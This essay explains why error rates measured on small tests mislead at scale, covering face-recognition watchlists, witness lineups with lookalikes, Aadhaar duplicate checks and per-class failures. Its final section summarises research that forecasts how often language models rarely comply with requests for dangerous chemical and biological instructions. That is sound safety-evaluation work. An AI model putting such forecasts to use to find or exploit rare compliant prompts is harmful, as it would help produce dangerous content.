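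The share of alerts that are correct depends on how many people on the watchlist walk past, and no test of the software can measure that number. If 1,000 of the 100,000 passersby were on the watchlist, the same system would produce 900 true alerts and 99 false ones, so 90 percent of alerts would be correct.

A longer watchlist doesn't necessarily lower the share of correct alerts. With ten times as many names, the FPIR rises to about 1 percent under the binomial formula, which means about 1,000 false alerts. If the added people are as likely to walk past as the original ones, true alerts also rise tenfold, from nine to 90, and the share stays at 8 percent. But if the police add people who live in other cities, there are still only nine true alerts alongside the 1,000 false ones.

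Cuellar and colleagues list false positive rates of 0.0001 percent for face recognition, 0.1 percent for fingerprint examiners and 1.01 percent for firearm comparison, though they note that critics have questioned the methods behind these figures. If the face recognition figure is a false match rate (FMR), which is measured per comparison, it makes searches of a large gallery look much safer than they are.

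### Deciding whether a person is enrolled at all

Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, measured how well a threshold separates enrolled people from strangers when photographs get worse. They used police portraits of Black men, and then blurred or shrunken copies of them, to search galleries of 2,500 to about 13,000 people. A threshold of 0.495, set using good portraits, sorted 99.8 percent of the good portraits correctly. When they shrank the portraits to 14 by 14 pixels, the same threshold accepted fewer than 2 percent of the enrolled people.

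The best threshold ranged from 0.296 to 0.519 across the conditions tested, depending mostly on the quality of the photograph. An operator who doesn't know how bad the next photograph will be can't choose the right threshold for it. Even with the best threshold for each gallery, the system sorted only 63 to 72 percent of the smallest portraits correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

The researchers propose a rule that needs no threshold. They ran each search through ten copies of a face recognition network, which differed only in their random starting weights, and treated the person as enrolled only if all ten ranked the same person first. With the smallest portraits, this rule rejected 97 to 98 percent of strangers, compared with 62 to 72 percent for the best threshold. But it accepted only 28 to 46 percent of enrolled people, so its overall accuracy was about the same as the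 best threshold's. When it accepted an enrolled person, it identified them correctly at least 97 percent of the time, compared with 66 to 84 percent for the best threshold.

This rule would not be safe for scanning a crowd. With good portraits and a gallery of 12,500 people, all ten networks agreed on a wrong person for 6.1 percent of strangers. At that rate, a crowd of 100,000 strangers would produce about 6,100 false alerts. The rule is better suited to an investigator who already has reason to think the suspect is enrolled.

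Projecting the rule's error rate to a larger gallery would also be risky. As the gallery grew from 2,500 to 12,500 people, the share of strangers the rule accepted fell from 8.3 to 6.1 percent, whereas the binomial formula predicts a rise for a threshold. With more candidates to choose from, the networks disagreed more often. Pangelinan and colleagues warn that this could change in a much larger gallery, where one lookalike may resemble the stranger closely enough for all ten networks to choose it. That seems especially likely for networks with the same design and training data.

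### Classes that always fail

An average can also hide a class that the system never gets right. If a classifier has 1,000 equally common classes and an accuracy of 99.5 percent, it could get up to five classes wrong every time. A test on 100 randomly chosen classes, even with the full label set as candidates, would include none of the five about 59 percent of the time. Failing classes that are rare in use hardly affect the average. A disease that accounts for one patient in 10,000 lowers a diagnostic system's accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points, even if the system misses every case.

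False match rates can also differ widely between groups of people. Cuellar and colleagues found higher error rates for women and for Black people, and the highest for Black women. A developer making a safety claim should therefore report the error rate of the worst group or class, and the number of people or classes it is based on. The worst of many small groups will look bad partly by chance, so the developer should test that group again on new data before drawing conclusions.

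### What witnesses do with a lookalike

A developer may argue that false positives do little harm because people check them. In some police investigations, one check is a photo lineup. An officer mixes a photo of the person found by the face search with photos of people known to be innocent, called fillers, and asks a witness whether any of them is the culprit.

*What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* tests this check in an experiment with 104 participants at the University of Notre Dame. Each participant first studied a photograph of a "suspect" and picked out four more photographs of the same man from a set of eight. After a short break, the participant looked at six lineup photographs one at a time and said whether each showed the suspect. Some lineups contained the suspect and five fillers. In the others, the researchers replaced him with the most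 similar other person a face search found in a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 photographs.

| Who was in the lineup with the fillers | Lineups | Picked that person | Picked a filler | Picked nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The suspect | 102 | 54.9% | 14.7% | 30.4% |
| Lookalike from 500 photographs | 208 | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% |
| Lookalike from 5,000 photographs | 208 | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% |
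| Lookalike from about 24,000 photographs | 104 | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% |

Participants picked the innocent lookalike more than twice as often when he came from the largest gallery. Picking a filler is also an error, but the police know the fillers are innocent, so only picking the lookalike is likely to lead to an arrest.

False matches from a larger gallery are harder for a witness to reject, so the witness's errors aren't independent of the software's errors. A developer therefore can't measure how often witnesses reject false matches from a small gallery and assume the same rate will hold for a larger one.

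The experiment gives only a rough estimate of the size of this effect. The 20.2 percent comes from 21 picks, spread over lookalikes of six suspects, so one or two unusually good lookalikes could account for much of the increase. The statistical tests treat the lineups as independent and don't allow for this. The researchers also replaced two of the suspects before they tested the largest gallery.

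The largest gallery came from a later release of the photograph collection, so it may have differed in more than size. The average similarity between suspect and lookalike rose by 0.07 when the gallery grew tenfold, from 500 to 5,000 photographs, but by 0.16 when it then grew only about fivefold. The second increase is surprisingly large if only the size changed. The share of participants who picked the lookalike also hardly changed between the first two galleries.

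Participants who picked somebody were more confident with lineups from the largest gallery (an average of 6.2 on a ten-point scale) than with lineups from the middle one (5.4). The difference between the largest gallery and the smallest (5.8) could be due to chance. The evidence that large galleries make witnesses more confident in their mistakes is therefore weaker than the evidence that they cause more mistakes.

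All the suspects were Black men, and the participants had studied photographs at leisure instead of seeing a crime. The participants also played the role of witnesses, but in many police departments a trained examiner chooses from the software's candidates first. The researchers summarize several studies of such examiners. In one, professionals picked the right person about 70 percent of the time from the eight most similar passport photographs in a gallery of over a million. Other studies found that examiners did worse with longer candidate lists. They also found that lists from more accurate software were harder to judge because the wrong faces on them looked more alike.

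Police galleries can be far larger than any in this experiment. Before the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Michigan, the police searched about 49 million photographs, and an examiner chose the ninth of 243 candidates. Under an Indiana law that took effect in 2026, police who identify a suspect by face recognition may hold a lineup only if they have other evidence against that person. This requirement doesn't depend on an error rate measured in a smaller gallery.

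### Projecting Aadhaar to 1.2 billion people

The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) had to project error rates to an entire country. When someone applies for an Aadhaar number, UIDAI searches its database with the applicant's fingerprints and irises to check whether they already have one. A false positive wrongly flags the applicant as already enrolled, and a miss lets somebody enroll twice. In an answer to parliament, India's Ministry of Planning quoted a 2009 committee that had warned that fingerprint accuracy at this scale was uncertain, because nobody had run such checks on a database of more than about 50 million people.

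UIDAI's first projection came from a pilot in 2010. According to UIDAI's *Role of Biometric Technology in Aadhaar Enrollment*, an analysis of 40,000 people showed that fingerprints and irises together were adequate for a much larger database, with "reasonable expectations" of extending the check to all residents. Privacy International's *ID systems analysed* objects that the pilot ignored scale. The arithmetic supports this objection, since 40,000 people form about 800 million pairs. Even if none of those pairs had falsely matched, by the rule of 3 the FMR could still have been high enough to produce 4.5 false matches per search in a database of 1.2 billion.

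The second projection had a much better basis. By the end of 2011, UIDAI had enrolled 84 million people, and it measured an FPIR of 0.057 percent and an FNIR of 0.035 percent on the working system. At a million applications a day, staff would have to review about 570 false positives daily. In a press release, UIDAI (2012) announced that the system could handle 1.2 billion people, about 14 times as many. The release gives no projected FPIR. Prakash (2016) points out that UIDAI had written that FPIR grows linearly with the size of the database and would stay manageable at full enrollment, but never said how high it would go.

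Mathews (2016) calculated in *Flaws in the UIDAI Process* (*Economic and Political Weekly*) that a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.057 percent with 84 million people enrolled implies a false match rate (FMR) of about one in 146 billion. With 1.2 billion enrolled, the binomial formula then gives an FPIR of about 0.82 percent, or 8,200 reviews per million applicants instead of 570.

Mathews's main result was that one in 121 people would match somebody else. This counts both people in each false match, so the number of wrongly flagged applicants is about half as large. It also covers the whole enrollment, including early applicants, who are compared against a smaller database. Mathews's earlier summary, *biometric identification*, estimates that up to 4.9 million applicants would be wrongly flagged, or about one in 244. It also estimates that the FMR in the field was almost six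 times what the scanner makers' specifications implied, though this depends on Mathews's inference about how UIDAI combined fingerprints and irises.

As the FPIR rises, a flag becomes weaker evidence of a duplicate. UIDAI estimated that about 0.5 percent of applications were real duplicates. At that rate, about 90 percent of flags would be correct with 84 million people enrolled, but Deccan Herald's *Enrolment failure rate minimal* took the FPIR to mean that 99.94 percent of flags were correct. For the last 100 million people to enroll, Mathews projected 1.28 million flags, 780,000 of which would be wrong.

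UIDAI's rebuttal, *Erring on Aadhaar* (2016), accused Mathews of "serious mathematical errors" and of leaving out how UIDAI handles duplicates in practice. Mathews's *A request for specifics* (2016) asks what the errors were and reproduces UIDAI's answer. UIDAI argued that extrapolating from a single data point can be misleading, especially for a system that combines several biometrics, and that manual review ensures that no one is denied an Aadhaar number because of a false positive. Mathews replied that the projection holds because the comparisons are independent, however many biometrics the system uses.

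Mathews is right that the number of biometrics does not affect the formula, which needs only the FMR of the combined decision. The assumption of independence is more doubtful, because some applicants probably resemble many more people than others do. By Jensen's inequality, however, such differences can only make the true FPIR lower than the projection. One data point is therefore enough for an upper limit, as long as later applicants are similar as a group to earlier ones and UIDAI keeps the same software and threshold.

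UIDAI's better argument is that FPIR was the wrong quantity to worry about. If a reviewer corrects a false positive, the applicant is delayed but still gets an identity number. The system's safety then depends on whether reviewers stay accurate when they have to handle about 14 times as many false positives per million applicants. UIDAI described the number of people wrongly refused after review as negligible but gave no rate.

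India's state auditor, the CAG, found Aadhaar numbers issued to different residents with the same biometric data, and took this as a sign of flaws in the duplicate check. These cases show that errors got through, but they don't give an error rate, so we can't use them to tell which projection was closer.

### A curve that bent after 50 million

*Towards Billion-scale Multi-modal Biometric Search* (Koner, Naik and colleagues, 2026) reports later measurements from a different system, a prototype that uses the face as well as fingerprints and irises. The researchers, most of them UIDAI staff, held the FPIR at 0.1 percent and measured the FNIR in galleries of up to 220 million people drawn from the Aadhaar database.

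| People in the gallery | FNIR at an FPIR of 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.15% |
| 5 million | 0.20% |
| 10 million | 0.25% |
| 20 million | 0.28% |
| 50 million | 0.4% |
| 100 million | 1.2% |
| 150 million | 2.2% |
| 200 million | 3% |
| 220 million | 4% |

The false negative identification rate (FNIR) rises almost linearly with the logarithm of the gallery size up to 20 million people. Extending that line to 220 million gives an FNIR of about 0.4 percent, a tenth of the measured value. A power law fitted to the same results gives about 0.5 percent. Neither curve predicts the steeper rise beyond 20 million, even though 220 million is only 11 times as large.

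Koner and colleagues don't explain the sudden rise. It may have happened because some of the people they treated as strangers were already enrolled under another number. The test used about 35,000 strangers, so at an FPIR of 0.1 percent the 35 highest-scoring searches determine the threshold. A larger gallery would contain more of these duplicates, and a few dozen would be enough to raise the threshold and increase the misses.

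The prototype is far from ready for the whole database of about 1.55 billion records. With 220 million people enrolled, it missed 0.3 percent of duplicates at an FPIR of 0.5 percent and 4 percent at an FPIR of 0.1 percent. Under the binomial formula, the threshold that gives an FPIR of 0.1 percent in this gallery would give 0.5 percent in one five times larger. With 1.1 billion people enrolled, the prototype would therefore miss about 4 percent of duplicates at an FPIR of 0.5 percent, where UIDAI's target is to miss 0.1 percent. The researchers acknowledge that reaching full scale will take significant innovations.

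This doesn't show that the system now in use has the same problem. UIDAI runs three commercial products, and the researchers could compare them with the prototype only on a standard benchmark gallery of 20 million, about 1/78 the size of the real database.

### Testing with every label present

A full-list test, which lets the system choose from every label it will have in use, requires verified answers only for the test items. If those items come from 100 of 10,000 categories, each of the other 9,900 needs only a name or a stored example. If a face-search vendor can't have access to the customer's gallery, the customer can run the test on its own computers.

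The amount of computing is manageable for a system that compares fixed embeddings. The Aadhaar prototype makes about 100 searches a second in a gallery of 40 million on one server with eight graphics processors. The researchers' roughly 73,000 test searches would take that server about 12 minutes. At the same number of comparisons per second, running them against all 1.55 billion records would take about eight hours, not counting the time to load the data. Converting the old records into embeddings for the new software takes the most computing, but a buyer would have to do that anyway before using it.

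A full gallery can contain unknown duplicates and mislabeled people, so the tester should have someone check the highest-scoring false positives by hand. The test should also include some items whose correct match is not in the gallery.

### Counting classes and reporting an upper limit

When developers can label items from only some classes, they should draw those classes at random and treat each class as one observation. Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 1,000 photographs from each of 100 random classes, always offering the full label set, and finds 500 errors, a rate of 0.5 percent. If the photographs were independent, the standard error would be about 0.02 percentage points. But if all 500 errors come from one of the 100 classes, which the classifier gets wrong half the time, treating each class as one observation gives a standard error of 0.5 points, more than 20 times as large.

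An upper limit on the share of bad categories is more useful for a safety claim than the average. If one of 100 tested categories is bad, the developer can say with 95 percent confidence that at most about 4.7 percent of all categories are that bad. If none is bad, the limit is 3 percent by the rule of 3, which could still be 300 of the 10,000 categories. To show that fewer than one category in 1,000 is bad, the developer would need to test about 3,000 without finding a bad one.

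An upper limit covers only sampling uncertainty. In their main test with 20 million people enrolled, Koner and colleagues found 18 misses in 37,835 searches, an FNIR of about 0.05 percent. If the searches were independent, the 95 percent upper limit would be 0.07 percent, well below UIDAI's target. But in their gallery-size experiment, the FNIR was 0.28 percent for the same number of people and the same FPIR, and they don't explain the difference. If both figures are right, something other than chance differed between the two tests, so a buyer can rely on a statistical limit only under the conditions of the test that produced it.

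### Testing again when labels are added

If the classifier's score for each class doesn't depend on the other classes in the list, the developer can compare the old test items with only the new classes, which takes little work. The new classes also need their own test items, because results for the old classes don't show how well the system recognizes the new ones. After retraining, or for a language model that reads the whole list at once, the developer needs to test all the items again.

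An operator can schedule tests by gallery size, for example each time the gallery doubles, so that the operator never relies on an extrapolation ratio above 2. The operator should also test early if a new group joins, such as the siblings in a school district.

Between tests, a watchlist operator can track the false positive identification rate (FPIR) without labeling anything. When nearly all passers-by are strangers, the share who set off an alert is close to the FPIR. In the example with 100,000 passers-by, the system produces about 109 alerts, so a rise to 200 with the same kind of crowd would be a clear warning that the FPIR had gone up. Alert counts don't show how many people the system misses. To measure misses, the operator could enroll some staff members and have them walk past the cameras.

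### Forecasting rare failures of language models

Developers of language models also have to project from a small test to a much larger deployment, though the number of requests grows rather than the number of classes. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast failures that don't appear in a test of a few hundred requests but may appear among tens of thousands.

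A request's elicitation probability is the probability that it produces a harmful answer. A model may refuse a request almost every time and still comply once in a million attempts. A test that records one answer per request would almost always count this as a success, just as a small gallery is unlikely to contain a rare lookalike. Measuring the probability itself shows how close the model comes to failing on each request.

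If n requests have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and the model answers each request once, then:

probability of at least one harmful answer = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

When all the probabilities are equal, this is the binomial formula for FPIR, with requests in place of enrolled people. If each of a million requests has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, they will probably produce at least one harmful answer, even though the average request is extremely safe.

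The researchers use extreme value theory to forecast the worst request in a larger set. They take the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and fit a line to them after a transformation. In effect, they assume that the negative logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in requests. Suppose the worst request in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The negative logarithm has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third, to about 2.7, the worst request in 10,000 has a probability of about 0.2 percent. For 100,000 requests, the highest probability is about 1.7 percent.

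The researchers tested this on Anthropic models from 2024, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true worst probability 86 percent of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, 72 percent of forecasts were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the danger in 34 percent of forecasts, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities.

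Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which is quick to compute. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole answers from one model and checked them for a key word. They forecast whether any request in the larger set would succeed more than half the time, and were right in 75 percent of cases. An error by a factor of ten would make most accuracy figures useless, but it may be acceptable to a developer who only needs to know whether a failure is likely.

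Unlike a projection of average accuracy, the method forecasts the worst case, which safety often depends on, and uses data from requests that haven't yet failed. Developers of classifiers could do something similar by recording how far the right class's score exceeds the next highest score for each item.

Jones and colleagues assume that the requests a model receives in use come from the same source as those in the test. They didn't study what happens when the source changes, and they note that attackers may adapt their requests to the model. Projecting accuracy to a larger set of classes has the same problem when a customer adds classes that resemble one another more than the tested ones did.

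They also tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, while deployed models receive billions of requests a day. They expect the method to extend to that scale because it takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 requests to a billion is a millionfold increase, and the Aadhaar prototype's miss rate stopped following its trend line at an 11-fold increase.
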